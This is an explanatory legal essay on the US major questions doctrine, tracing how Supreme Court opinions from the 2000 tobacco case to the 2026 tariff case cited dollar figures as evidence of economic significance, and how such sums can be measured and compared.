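# Economic cost and dollar amounts as triggers of the major questions doctrine

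## What the major questions doctrine is and what a large sum does in it

Under the major questions doctrine, United States courts expect clear authority from Congress before they read a statute to let the executive branch decide matters of vast economic and political significance. Since 2021 the Supreme Court has relied on the doctrine to block a nationwide ban on evictions, a vaccination-or-testing mandate for large employers, a federal plan to move electricity generation away from coal, and the cancellation of student debt. Three justices also relied on it in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), in which the Court struck down President Trump's emergency tariffs.

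In several of these cases the justices cited a sum of money as one reason for thinking the question major. Such sums fall under the economic significance part of the test, which concerns the size of the costs, spending or other economic effects of a claimed power. A large sum raises the level of authority that the government has to show, but it does not make the government's action unlawful.

### Delegation, overreach and unclear statutes

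The Constitution gives Congress the power to make federal laws and the executive branch the duty to carry them out. Congress cannot foresee everything, so it often writes a statute in general terms and leaves an agency to settle the details through rules that bind the public. This grant of decision-making power is called delegation. In the Clean Air Act, for instance, Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set emission limits for power plants according to the "best system of emission reduction" and left the agency to work out what that system was. Justice Elena Kagan, the doctrine's most persistent critic on the Court, has argued that Congress has good reason to delegate broadly, because agencies have expertise that legislators lack and can respond when circumstances change.

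An agency has only the power that Congress gave it. If it exceeds that power, people harmed by its action can ask a court to set the action aside. The difficult cases involve statutes whose wording can be read broadly. Congress authorized the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) to adopt measures necessary to prevent the spread of disease, and during the COVID-19 pandemic the agency relied on that wording to stop landlords across the country from evicting tenants. The Supreme Court doubted that Congress had given a public health agency control over landlords and tenants nationwide, though it did not question that a ban on evictions would slow the virus.

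For forty years, courts handled unclear statutes with a two-step test from a 1984 case, *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council*. Ronald Levin, an administrative law scholar at Washington University in St. Louis, describes the test in *The Major Questions Doctrine*, which he wrote while *Chevron* still stood. The judge first asked whether Congress had directly addressed the precise question. If it had, the judge followed Congress. If it had not, the judge accepted the agency's reading so long as it was reasonable, which lawyers call deference. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and courts now interpret statutes independently, according to PolicyRisk's summary of current law.

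### From tobacco to power plants

The major questions doctrine developed within the *Chevron* framework. Most accounts begin with *FDA v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (2000). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had issued rules restricting the sale of tobacco to minors, reasoning that its power over "drugs" covered nicotine. The statute's wording gave this argument reasonable support, since Congress had defined drugs broadly enough to include most things people consume to affect the body, but the Court ruled against the agency, five to four.

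Justice Sandra Day O'Connor gave several reasons. The FDA's task was to ensure that products were safe and effective, and no cigarette could be safe. The agency had assured Congress for decades that it had no power over tobacco, and Congress had passed its own, milder laws, such as those on warning labels, in light of those assurances. O'Connor added only near the end of a long opinion that in "extraordinary cases" a court may hesitate before it infers a delegation from ambiguous words, and that Congress would not have delegated a decision of such "economic and political significance" so cryptically. Levin stresses how modest this was. Economic importance was one of many considerations that O'Connor used to answer the first *Chevron* question, and she announced no general requirement of clear authorization.

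Later courts most often quote Justice Antonin Scalia's sentence in *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014) that the Court expects Congress to speak clearly if it wishes to assign an agency decisions of vast economic and political significance. The EPA had read "air pollutant" to include greenhouse gases in a permit program for buildings and industrial plants, which would have extended the program to millions of small sources such as hotels and offices. The agency agreed that this would be unworkable and tried to confine the program to large emitters. Scalia held the reading unreasonable at the second *Chevron* step. Levin thinks Scalia probably meant the lack of a clear statement from Congress to count against the agency without automatically defeating it. The justices who quoted him in the eviction case of 2021 and the employer vaccination case of 2022 gave the sentence more force than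 that. The Court decided both cases quickly, the first six days after the application and the second six days after oral argument.

*West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) was the first Supreme Court majority opinion to use the doctrine's name, according to the Congressional Research Service (2022). The case concerned the EPA's 2015 Clean Power Plan. The EPA had usually set limits that a power plant could meet by running more cleanly, but the plan's limits were so strict that no existing coal plant could meet them without cutting its output or paying for cleaner generation elsewhere. The EPA projected that coal's share of the country's electricity would fall from 38% in 2014 to 27% by 2030. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six justices, held that a change of this kind required "clear congressional authorization", not merely a plausible reading of the statute, and that the EPA lacked it. A Cato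 Institute article, also called *West Virginia v. EPA*, faulted Roberts for skimping on statutory analysis and giving lower courts little guidance. A year later, in *Biden v. Nebraska*, the Court rejected the government's argument that the doctrine should cover only regulation and not benefits such as debt relief.

### Refusing deference and demanding clear authorization

Over this period, the effect of calling a question "major" changed. At first it meant, at most, that the court would not defer to the agency. *King v. Burwell* (2015) is the clearest example. The Internal Revenue Service had ruled that people who bought health insurance on federally run exchanges could receive tax credits. The Court considered the question too important to leave to the agency, interpreted the statute itself, and upheld the credits. Refusing to defer therefore does not favor either side.

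A judge who demands clear authorization presumes that Congress did not grant the power, and the government loses unless it can show that the statute's wording or context plainly did. How plain the grant must be is still uncertain. Levin notes that the Court has considered the government's other arguments even in cases where it applied the presumption, which would be pointless if only explicit words counted. Kagan objects that the presumption can defeat the best reading of a statute as well as a strained one.

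*Chevron* has been overruled. If courts no longer defer to agencies about what statutes mean, a special refusal to defer in major cases adds nothing. A large sum can then help bring about only the doctrine's other effect, the demand for clear authorization.

### Money among the other signs

In *West Virginia*, the Supreme Court (2022) said the doctrine applies when the "history and the breadth" of the authority an agency asserts, and its economic and political significance, give judges a "reason to hesitate". Money is therefore part of one factor, economic and political significance, which judges consider alongside the history and breadth of the authority.

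History mostly concerns whether the agency is using its power in a new way. The Court found it telling that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, in half a century, had never used its power over workplace hazards to impose anything like a vaccination mandate. Breadth concerns what else the government could do if its reading were right. In the eviction case, the justices worried that the same reading would let the CDC require free grocery deliveries or free computers. Political significance covers such things as a fierce national debate, or Congress having considered similar measures and declined to pass them.

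A case can show some of these signs without the others. Roberts's list of earlier examples included *Gonzales v. Oregon* (2006), about doctors who prescribe drugs for assisted suicide, though Levin points out that nobody could credibly describe the economic effects of that practice as vast. In *Biden v. Missouri* (2022), the Court allowed a vaccination requirement covering millions of healthcare workers, although four dissenters invoked the doctrine. The majority did not respond to that argument, and reasoned that the rule lay within the agency's ordinary responsibilities and matched its past practice. In the student loan case, the dissenters observed that the Secretary of Education had not relied on an old or minor provision, but the majority still found a major question. A large sum therefore seems to be strong evidence of a major question, but the Court has never said that it is always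 necessary or that it would be sufficient by itself.

### How the justices divided over the tariffs

*Learning Resources* is the most recent test of the doctrine. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets the President, after declaring an emergency over a foreign threat, "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. In 2025 President Trump relied on those words to impose duties of at least 10% on goods from all trading partners, along with separate duties on Canada, Mexico and China. On February 20, 2026, six justices held that the statute does not authorize tariffs, though they did not all agree on the reasoning.

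Roberts, joined by Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, relied on the major questions doctrine. No President had used the statute for tariffs in its half century. The claimed power had no limit of amount, duration or product, whereas Congress's actual tariff laws capped rates, set time limits or required investigations. Roberts wrote that the economic stakes "dwarf those of other major questions cases". Tariffs are also taxes, and the Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress. He therefore required clear authorization and found none.

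Kagan, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, reached the same result without the doctrine because she thought an ordinary reading of the text in context was enough. She counted nine verbs and eleven objects in the key provision, which combine into 99 things a President may do, and observed that none of the 98 besides the one in dispute raises revenue.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh, joined in dissent by Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, endorsed the doctrine but argued that IEEPA satisfied it and, alternatively, that it should not apply to tariffs because they are a tool of foreign affairs (Dreeben 2026, *Constitutional Duels in the Court’s Rejection of Trump’s Tariffs*). The first argument shows how limited the role of a large sum is. Kavanaugh accepted that the tariffs had major economic and political significance and that the President therefore needed clear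 authorization, but he found that authorization in the statute and would have let the tariffs stand.

Only two other justices joined the major questions part of Roberts's opinion, so that part lacks a majority. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *Supreme Court's Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026), told litigants that they could now cite Roberts's rejection of any exception for emergencies or foreign affairs. They can, but the justices split three to three on his view of foreign affairs.

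### Is the doctrine now weaker?

Levin's July 2026 essay for The Regulatory Review, *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine*, argues that the doctrine had no visible effect on the tariff decision. Kagan's reasons for rejecting the tariffs were essentially the same as Roberts's, and nothing in Roberts's opinion suggests that he would have decided any point differently without the doctrine. Barrett described the doctrine as an ordinary application of reading text in context, and Levin reads her as having backed away from it, leaving her support "nominal at best". He expects the doctrine to matter less, though he does not expect the Court to abandon it openly.

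Gorsuch defended the doctrine at full strength in a 46-page concurrence, arguing mainly from history. He wrote that Congress is the principal in matters of legislative power and executive officials are its agents, and that courts have long read agents' powers narrowly when an agent claims something out of the ordinary. An English court held in 1827 that a man with sweeping written authority to act in another's affairs could not accept certain debts on the other's behalf, because the document did not expressly allow it. Another held in 1841 that the manager of a mine could not borrow on the owner's credit without express authority, even in an emergency. On this account *Chevron* was the departure from tradition, and its end removed the conflict. Gorsuch also rejected the charge that the doctrine is hostile to agencies, and called it "pro-Congress". A private principal can dismiss an agent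 who oversteps, but once a court has read a doubtful statute in the President's favor, Congress would usually have to get a repeal past the President's veto.

He added that Kagan and her colleagues were inconsistent because they had read broad statutes generously in earlier cases but read this one narrowly. Levin replies that judges regularly read one broad statute more expansively than another when the context differs, which seems right. The historical argument is harder to dismiss, although Barrett answered that such cases show a background convention about how to read grants of power and do not allow judges to reject a statute's most natural reading.

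Levin's conclusion may be a little strong. Requiring clear authorization changes the result only when an ordinary reading of the statute favors the government, and six justices thought it did not here, so the case was a poor test of the doctrine's force. Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett and the three dissenters still accept some version of the doctrine. Dreeben also doubts that Kagan will become less favorable to agencies in more routine regulatory disputes, where the old division could well return.

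In a major questions dispute, somebody will give the judge a dollar figure, and the opinions offer no procedure for dealing with it. The judge has to decide whether it is the right figure, whether to believe it, what to compare it with, and how much it should count beside novelty and breadth. People who delegate tasks to AI agents, meaning AI systems that take actions such as placing orders or moving money on someone's behalf, have a related problem. A general instruction will cover most of what the agent does, but at some sum it should stop and ask. Whether the agent could use a judge's method to tell when depends on what that method is, and the evidence for it is in the figures the Court has used.

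## The sums the Supreme Court has cited, case by case

Most of the evidence about how the Supreme Court uses dollar amounts in major questions cases comes from eight decisions issued from 2000 to 2026. The sums in these decisions range from an unspecified number of billions to $15 trillion, and they do not all measure the same thing. In three of the opinions, the dollar figures appear outside the passage that explains why the question was major.

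### Tobacco: an industry with no figure attached

In the earliest case, *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corporation* (2000), the FDA claimed power over the entire tobacco industry, but its rule only barred sales to anyone under 18, made shops check the photo identification of customers under 27, and restricted vending machines and advertising. O'Connor's reasoning depended on what would follow if cigarettes counted as medical devices, not on what these restrictions would cost. The FDA would have had to ban cigarettes, because it had found that tobacco killed more than 400,000 people a year and the statute did not let it leave so dangerous a device on the market.

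O'Connor called tobacco "a significant portion of the American economy" but gave no figure. She was considering the size of the industry the FDA would control, which will nearly always be far larger than the cost of a particular rule. The FDA lost the case. It gained authority over tobacco only when Congress passed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act, according to the O'Connor Institute's page on *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corporation*.

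### Greenhouse gas permits: the EPA's own arithmetic

*Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014) has by far the most detailed numbers of the eight cases. The Court explained that the Clean Air Act has two permit programs for stationary sources of pollution, such as factories and power plants. The construction program (Prevention of Significant Deterioration) requires a permit to build or modify a major facility, and the operating program (Title V) requires a permit to run one. Congress set the thresholds in the Act itself. A facility needs a permit if it could emit 100 tons a year of a pollutant, or in some cases 250. Ordinary buildings rarely emit that much of a conventional pollutant such as lead or sulfur dioxide, but a great many emit that much carbon dioxide.

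Scalia's opinion cited the EPA's estimates of what would happen if it applied those thresholds to greenhouse gases. Applications for construction permits would rise from about 800 a year to nearly 82,000, and the annual cost of administering them from $12 million to over $1.5 billion. The number of sources that needed operating permits would rise from fewer than 15,000 to about 6.1 million, and the annual administrative cost from $62 million to $21 billion. The newly covered sources would also face $147 billion in permitting costs, or roughly $24,000 each.

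These figures cover two kinds of cost. The administrative costs are public spending by the authorities that issue permits, usually state governments. The $147 billion is a compliance cost, meaning what regulated people and firms must spend to obey a rule. Scalia gave the administrative costs as annual amounts but stated no period for the $147 billion, so adding the figures together would be a mistake.

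The EPA calculated these sums in 2010 to explain why its Tailoring Rule raised the threshold for greenhouse gases to 100,000 tons a year. It did not intend anyone to pay them. Under the higher threshold, the program would have reached relatively few additional facilities. The government's lawyer told the justices that the additional sources the EPA wanted to regulate produced only about 3% of the country's greenhouse gases from stationary sources.

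Scalia still used the large figures because the Supreme Court held the Tailoring Rule invalid. An agency may not replace a number that Congress enacted with one it prefers. Without the rule, the EPA's reading of "air pollutant" would have required 6.1 million permits. The sums therefore reflected the agency's interpretation of the statute, not the program it planned to run. An agency that promises restraint may still have to answer for the cost of what its reading would allow or require.

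The dollar figures also mattered less to the opinion's reasoning than their size suggests. Scalia gave two reasons for rejecting the EPA's interpretation. One, which he considered sufficient by itself, was that it would place excessive demands on limited government resources, and the dollar figures mainly support this reason. The other was that it would enormously expand the agency's authority without clear authorization from Congress. In that passage, which contains his often quoted sentence about vast economic and political significance, he counted facilities rather than dollars: tens of thousands that would need permission to build, and millions that would need permission to operate. The two passages are close together and the dollar figures surely influenced both, but Scalia never wrote that $147 billion made the question a major one.

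The EPA lost this part of the case five to four, according to Willamette Law Online's *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. Environmental Protection Agency et al* (2014). It won another part seven to two, so facilities that already needed a construction permit because of other pollutants would also have to use the best available technology to control greenhouse gases. By the government's count, those facilities produced about 83% of stationary-source emissions, so the agency got most of what it wanted.

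### Health insurance: billions a year in tax credits

The Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, gives tax credits to people with low and middle incomes who buy coverage on an online marketplace, or exchange. The law describes the exchange as "established by the State". By 2015 only 16 states and the District of Columbia had set one up, and the federal government ran the exchanges in the other states. The Internal Revenue Service claimed the power to give the credits in every state. Four Virginians who did not want to buy insurance sued, because the credits would lower their premiums enough that the law would require them to buy it.

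In *King v. Burwell* (2015), the Supreme Court described the availability of health insurance tax credits as a question of deep economic and political significance. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that this was so because the credits involved "billions of dollars in spending each year" and affected the price of insurance for millions of people. He gave no exact amount and named no one who had estimated it. The money was a transfer from the Treasury to people buying insurance, meaning that it changed hands without using up resources.

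Roberts set aside *Chevron* deference partly because of the sum. He added that the IRS had no expertise in designing health insurance policy, which made it even less likely that Congress had left the decision to the agency. He used economic evidence again when he interpreted the statute, this time in the government's favor. One study that the Supreme Court cited predicted that without the credits, premiums in the affected states would rise by 47% and enrollment would fall by 70%. Another predicted 35% and 69%. Roberts thought it implausible that Congress had meant to wreck the insurance markets it was trying to improve, and the Court upheld the credits by six votes to three.

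Scalia cited a larger sum in his dissent. The New York Times reported his complaint that the Court had taken over a matter involving tens of billions of dollars that it should have left to Congress. Roberts had treated the money as a reason for judges, not the IRS, to interpret the statute, while Scalia thought it was a reason for judges to leave the words as Congress had written them.

### Evictions: rental aid as a stand-in

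The 2021 eviction case was the first of the eight in which the Court used a specific dollar amount to measure economic significance. The CDC had claimed the power to bar landlords in counties with substantial or high COVID-19 transmission from evicting tenants who met certain conditions, such as having lost income and having nowhere else to live. The order before the Court was due to run from August 3 to October 3.

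In *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2021), which concerned a federal eviction moratorium, the two sides disagreed about how much landlords stood to lose. The Supreme Court majority instead cited the nearly $50 billion that Congress had appropriated for emergency rental assistance, calling it "a reasonable proxy of the moratorium's economic impact". Nobody had estimated that the moratorium itself would cost $50 billion.

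The appropriation is a reasonable sign that unpaid rent was a very large national problem, but a weak measure of what this order would cost. The aid did not correspond to a two-month order, and money that goes toward unpaid rent reduces the landlords' losses it was supposed to represent. Justice Stephen Breyer pointed out in dissent that tenants still had to pay as much of the rent as they could. The majority answered that landlords had no guarantee of ever recovering the rest, which is fair, but a delayed or doubtful payment is not a total loss. Fortune (2021) gave the amount of aid more exactly as $46.5 billion and reported that state and local governments had distributed only about 11% of it, just over $5 billion.

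The same fund had earlier been a reason to leave the ban in place. In June the Court declined to lift the ban, and Kavanaugh, who cast the deciding vote, explained that the few weeks left before it expired would allow more of the aid to be distributed. By August the Court thought this reason had weakened, because the government had had additional months to distribute the money.

The $50 billion was also part of a fallback argument. The majority first concluded that it was a stretch to read an eviction ban into the statute, whose examples of permitted measures include fumigation and pest extermination. They then added that, even if the text were ambiguous, the scope of the claimed power would count against the government. Besides the cost, they noted that the order covered at least 80% of the country, including between 6 million and 17 million tenants at risk of eviction, and that it intruded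 on landlord and tenant law, which is normally left to the states. The CDC lost, with three justices dissenting. Breyer argued in dissent, in a point that no dollar amount could rebut, that everyone agreed the statute allowed quarantines, which arguably restrict people more than a limit on evictions does.

### Vaccination: a sum outside the argument

In *National Federation of Independent Business v. OSHA* (2022), the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) claimed the power to make large employers require their workers to be vaccinated against COVID-19 or tested every week. The states and employers who sued said that complying would cost them billions of dollars they could never recover and that hundreds of thousands of workers would quit. Summaries of the case often mention the billions, which the justices cited in the opinion as the challengers' claim.

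In *NFIB v. OSHA*, which OSHA lost six to three, the cost figure appears near the end of the opinion, where the Court was deciding whether to suspend the rule while the lawsuits continued. The Court set the figure beside the government's claim that the rule would save more than 6,500 lives, and said that weighing the two was not its role. To explain why the question was major, it relied instead on the number of people affected and the intrusion into their lives and health. When Roberts recalled the case in *Learning Resources*, he too described it as a mandate on 84 million Americans and gave no sum.

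### Coal: billions, and perhaps a trillion

The figure in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) is just as vague but better sourced. The EPA claimed the power to set emission limits strict enough to shift electricity generation away from coal nationwide. Roberts reported that the agency's own modeling predicted "billions of dollars in compliance costs", which consumers would bear through higher energy prices, along with the closure of dozens of coal plants and the loss of tens of thousands of jobs. Because the agency had published this prediction itself, its opponents did not have to prove that the plan was expensive.

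Roberts then cited a much larger number that people seldom quote. The Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics office, had projected that the plan would reduce gross domestic product by at least a trillion dollars by 2040, in 2009 prices. This number is larger than the compliance costs because it measures lost output across the whole economy, not just what power companies would pay. Both figures appear in the opening account of the facts, and neither mattered much to the legal analysis. When Roberts turned to the doctrine, he concentrated on the novelty of the plan and on whether Congress would have left it to the EPA to decide how much coal power the country should have. The Court ruled against the EPA, six to three.

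### Student loans: two estimates and the first comparison in dollars

The Secretary of Education claimed the power to cancel student debt under the HEROES Act of 2003, which lets the Secretary "waive or modify" the rules of federal loan programs in a national emergency. The plan would have cancelled up to $10,000 for each borrower with an income below $125,000, and up to $20,000 for those who had received Pell Grants, federal grants for students with financial need.

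Two estimates appear in the Supreme Court's *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), and commentators often confuse them. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the student loan forgiveness plan would cancel about $430 billion in principal, out of the $1.6 trillion that borrowers owed in total. The plan would have cleared the debts of 20 million people and lowered the median balance of another 23 million from $29,400 to $13,600. The other estimate, from a budget model at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, was that the plan would cost taxpayers between $469 billion and $519 billion, depending on how many borrowers it finally covered.

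Both figures measure a transfer from taxpayers to borrowers, but the $430 billion is the debt that would be canceled, and the Wharton range is the cost to the public of canceling it. Roberts did not explain why the cost should be higher than the debt. One might expect it to be lower, since borrowers would never have repaid some of the loans.

Roberts used the two figures for different purposes. He used the $430 billion to describe the power itself, and cited it repeatedly when asking whether the Secretary's permission to "modify" the loan rules extended that far. He took "modify" to mean modest changes, and earlier secretaries had used the Act for such things as reducing the number of tax forms borrowers had to file. He cited the Wharton range when discussing economic significance, which he called "staggering by any measure". He wrote that it was ten times the economic impact that the Court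 had found significant in the eviction case, and nearly a third of the government's $1.7 trillion in annual discretionary spending, the part of the budget that Congress sets each year.

The arithmetic is roughly right. The Wharton range is 9.4 to 10.4 times $50 billion, and the CBO figure would have given about 8.6. The range is 28% to 31% of annual discretionary spending, so "nearly one-third" is slightly generous, and it compares a one-time cancellation with a single year of spending. The comparison with the eviction case is more seriously flawed because the $50 billion was itself a proxy, though by 2023 the Court described it simply as the economic impact of the eviction ban. The ratio would mean more if the two sums were first converted to a common basis.

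None of this would have changed the result. Even the lower estimate is enormous, and Roberts noted that the dissenters did not dispute the extent of the plan's impact. Kagan argued instead that student loans were plainly the Secretary's business. Roberts replied that a program of this size looked more like the business of the congressional committees that approve spending. The Court ruled against the Secretary six to three, and Roberts maintained that the statute did not authorize the plan even on an ordinary reading.

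The case also depended on a much smaller sum, which had no bearing on whether the question was major. A court will hear a lawsuit only from someone the challenged action injures, and Missouri qualified because its public loan-servicing corporation expected to lose $44 million a year in fees.

#### Should benefits be exempt?

The government accepted that the major questions doctrine existed but argued that it should apply only when an agency regulates. It said that benefits do not impose heavy burdens on people's rights, as regulations can, so courts have less reason to worry that an agency providing them has gone further than Congress intended.

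Roberts rejected the distinction. Control over public money is among Congress's most important constitutional powers, and he thought it would be odd if concern about the separation of powers disappeared whenever the executive branch was giving money away. He added that the Court had never drawn such a line and that *King* had also involved a benefit.

His constitutional point is strong. A President who could spend hundreds of billions of dollars based on an uncertain reading of an old statute would have taken a decision from Congress just as surely as one who imposed a costly regulation, and taxpayers would bear the expense. His appeal to *King* is less convincing. *King* shows that a benefit can raise a question of great economic significance, but the Court only withheld deference in that case and upheld the credits under text it considered ambiguous. In *Nebraska*, the Court went further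 and required clear congressional authorization for a benefit.

### Tariffs: the largest sums so far

In *Learning Resources* (2026), the President claimed an unlimited power to impose tariffs. Roberts used the government's own claims about their economic importance against it, writing that the government "admits—indeed, boasts" that the consequences were astonishing. In its brief, the government had cited forecasts of a $4 trillion cut in the deficit and said that trade deals that rested on the tariffs could be worth $15 trillion.

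The $4 trillion is an improvement in the government's finances, and any part of it that comes from tariff revenue is a transfer from importers to the Treasury. The $15 trillion is the hoped-for value of deals with other countries. Neither is a cost in the ordinary sense, and Roberts gave no time period for either. A President defending a policy has an incentive to make its benefits sound large, and a more skeptical judge might have discounted both figures. That hardly mattered for Roberts's purpose, because it is hard to present a power as routine when its own defenders say it is worth trillions of dollars.

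He then wrote that these stakes "dwarf those of other major questions cases" and listed three for comparison: $430 billion in *Nebraska*, nearly $50 billion in the eviction case, and "billions of dollars in compliance costs" in *West Virginia*. These figures do not entirely match the earlier opinions. In *Nebraska*, he had measured economic significance by the Wharton range, not the $430 billion. For *West Virginia*, he used the smallest and vaguest figure available and left out the trillion dollars of lost output. The $4 trillion figure is larger than that estimate but does not dwarf it.

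Only Gorsuch and Barrett joined Roberts in this part of the opinion, so the comparison did not have the support of a majority of the Supreme Court. The Court ruled against the tariffs by six votes to three, but the other three justices in the majority did not rely on the sums.

### Comparison without a minimum

| Case | Power claimed | Sum and who produced it | Kind of money | Use in the opinion | Result |
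|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Brown & Williamson* (2000) | Regulate tobacco | No figure; a "significant portion" of the economy | Size of an industry | One reason to doubt that Congress had delegated the decision | FDA lost, 5–4 |
| *Utility Air* (2014) | Require permits based on greenhouse gases alone | Administrative costs up from $12 million to over $1.5 billion a year and from $62 million to $21 billion a year; $147 billion in permitting costs (EPA) | Public spending; compliance cost | Showed that the EPA's reading was unworkable | EPA lost on this point, 5–4 |
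| *King* (2015) | Give tax credits in every state | "Billions of dollars" a year (no source named) | Transfer | Reason not to defer to the IRS | Government won, 6–3 |
| *Alabama Association of Realtors* (2021) | Ban evictions | Nearly $50 billion (appropriated by Congress) | Rental aid, as a proxy for the ban's impact | Measure of economic significance | CDC lost, 6–3 |
| *NFIB v. OSHA* (2022) | Require vaccination or testing | Billions of dollars (states and employers) | Compliance cost | Reported in deciding whether to suspend the rule | OSHA lost, 6–3 |
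| *West Virginia* (2022) | Shift electricity generation away from coal | Billions of dollars (EPA); at least $1 trillion (Energy Information Administration) | Compliance cost; lost output | Background facts | EPA lost, 6–3 |
| *Nebraska* (2023) | Cancel student debt | $430 billion (CBO); $469–519 billion (Wharton) | Loan principal; cost to taxpayers | Description of the power; measure of economic significance | Secretary lost, 6–3 |
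| *Learning Resources* (2026) | Impose tariffs | $4 trillion and $15 trillion (projections in the government's brief) | Deficit reduction; value of trade deals | Measure of economic significance, for three justices | President lost, 6–3 |

None of these opinions sets a minimum dollar amount. The Court compares each new case with earlier ones, and for a long time it did so only by repeating their language. Scalia quoted O'Connor's phrase about a significant portion of the economy, and the eviction opinion quoted Scalia's sentence about vast significance. *Nebraska* was the first of the eight to compare dollar amounts between cases, and *Learning Resources* did the same three years later.

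Both times the new sum was far larger than the old one, which makes the argument easy, because if $50 billion was significant, $500 billion must be. That reasoning does not help a judge decide whether a $5 billion rule is significant. The Court has also not said in any of these cases that a sum was too small to matter, so judges have no insignificant sum to compare it with.

The smallest specific sum that the Court has used as a measure of economic significance, in a case where it also expected Congress to speak clearly, is the nearly $50 billion in rental aid. The "billions" in *King* and *West Virginia* are weaker evidence of a floor, because in *King* the Court only withheld deference, and in *West Virginia* the figure was part of the background. The $50 billion is also only the lowest amount to have come before the justices, who did not suggest that $40 billion, or $10 billion, would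 have changed their view.

The figures' sources are more consistent than their sizes. The Court has usually taken its numbers from the government rather than from a rule's challengers, who have an interest in making it look expensive. The EPA supplied the costs in *Utility Air* and one of the two estimates in *West Virginia*, the CBO supplied the loan principal, and the Trump administration's lawyers supplied the figures in the trillions. Only the figure in the vaccination case came openly from the challengers. Using the government's numbers spares the justices a dispute about the facts, since an agency can hardly object when a court quotes its own prediction. But the government often produced those numbers for another purpose, such as defending a higher permit threshold or advertising a trade policy.

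Roberts called the economic significance of the loan plan staggering "by any measure" and used the same three words about the President's claim of power over the economy in *Learning Resources*. He was probably right that the choice of measure made no difference for sums that large. A rule that costs industry $3 billion a year, saves the public $5 billion and moves $20 billion from one group to another would be harder to classify, because whether it looks large depends on which number the judge counts.

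## Choosing which sum to count

The Clean Power Plan had at least three cost estimates. Two were the billions of dollars in compliance costs and the trillion dollars of lost output. The third, which Oh Lam (2024) lists among the facts of the case in *Economic Significance in the Major Questions Doctrine*, was that consumers would pay over $200 billion more for electricity. All three could have been accurate at once because they measure different things. A judge who quotes only one of them partly determines how large the plan looks.

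### Lam's nine headings

Sarah Oh Lam, an economist and lawyer at the Technology Policy Institute in Washington, collected the economic facts from about twenty cases and sorted them under nine headings. Two headings are for the numbers of people and companies, and three are for the amounts of money in the whole economy's activity, the regulated industry's activity, and compliance costs. Two others are for substantial changes to the national economy and to the industry. The last two are stock phrases, "significant portion of the American economy" from the tobacco case and "significant regulatory action" from the executive branch's review of rules. Lam acknowledges that the doctrine does not rely on the second phrase.

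The headings fairly reflect what judges mention. They also match a list Kavanaugh drew up in 2017, when he dissented as an appeals judge in a case about internet rules. According to Oh Lam, he asked how much money was at stake for those the rule affected, how much it would change the overall economy, how many people it would affect, and how closely Congress and the public were following the issue.

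Actual sums are hard to sort into this scheme. Lam's summary table has a column for "Cost to Industry", which includes the $46.5 billion in rental aid and the $469 billion to $519 billion for student loans. Neither was a cost to an industry, since the aid went toward rent that tenants owed and taxpayers would have paid for the loans. The column also mixes what state governments would spend on issuing greenhouse gas permits with what businesses would spend on obtaining them. In her text, Lam lists the rental aid under both activity in the economy and activity in the industry.

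Lam distinguishes costs from transfers in her introduction, but the nine headings mostly sort sums by how widely an effect spreads. They don't specify what kind of money is counted, over how many years, or compared with what. The headings serve Lam's purpose of learning which facts courts notice, but two readers would need more detail to calculate the same number.

### Resources used up and money moved

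A compliance cost uses up resources, such as the labor and steel in a factory's new filter, while a transfer uses up few beyond those needed to administer it. Public spending can pay for resources, such as a permit officer's labor, or it can be a transfer, such as a benefit check. Lost output is the value of goods and services that nobody produces because of the policy.

The difference is large for tariffs. The CBO estimated in June 2025 that the tariffs then in place would raise $2.5 trillion in taxes over ten years and leave real GDP 0.6% lower by 2035, according to the National Taxpayers Union's *Congressional Budget Office Confirms Massive Cost of Trump Tariffs*. Most of the $2.5 trillion would be a transfer, while the 0.6% reduction in GDP would be lost output.

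The doctrine is about whether Congress would have left a decision to someone else. Legislators care a good deal about who gets the money, and much of what Congress decides each year is who pays whom. A judge assessing economic significance should therefore count transfers as well as compliance costs and lost output, which measure the burden on the economy. Transfers should be listed separately, and nobody should add them to compliance costs to make a bigger total.

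The Court has counted both government transfers and private compliance costs without explaining how they compare. Gorsuch wrote in his *West Virginia* concurrence that an agency needs clear authorization to require "billions of dollars in spending" by private persons or entities. The quoted words come from *King*, as Oh Lam's citation shows, where they described transfers from the Treasury.

### Gross or net, and compared with what

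A rule that costs $100 billion and brings $101 billion in benefits has a net benefit of $1 billion. That is the right number for deciding whether the rule is worthwhile, but a poor guide to who should decide, because a choice between two very large amounts is important even when they nearly cancel. Gross costs seem the better measure for this purpose, and the Court has looked at them, over Kagan's objection in *West Virginia* that the plan's benefits far outweighed its costs.

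Gross figures can still mislead when they count turnover as gain. The $15 trillion in the tariff case is the President's projection of what other countries had committed to pay. The Department of Justice's *Opening Brief for the Respondents in No. 24-1287* (2025) describes commitments that include European promises to buy $750 billion of American energy and invest $600 billion. Neither sum is all gain, because the sellers give up the energy and the foreign investors expect a return.

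Every estimate also depends on what would have happened otherwise. The Congressional Budget Office's *Costs of Suspending Student Loan Payments and Canceling Debt* (2022) put the debt to be cancelled at about $430 billion and the cost of cancelling it at about $400 billion. The cost is a present value, the lump sum today that is worth the same as a stream of future payments. Many borrowers had repayment plans tied to their income, and the government would eventually have forgiven part of their loans anyway, which lowers the cost. Others would have repaid in full with interest, which raises it. The estimated cost can therefore be above or below the debt, which may be part of the reason Wharton's estimate was higher.

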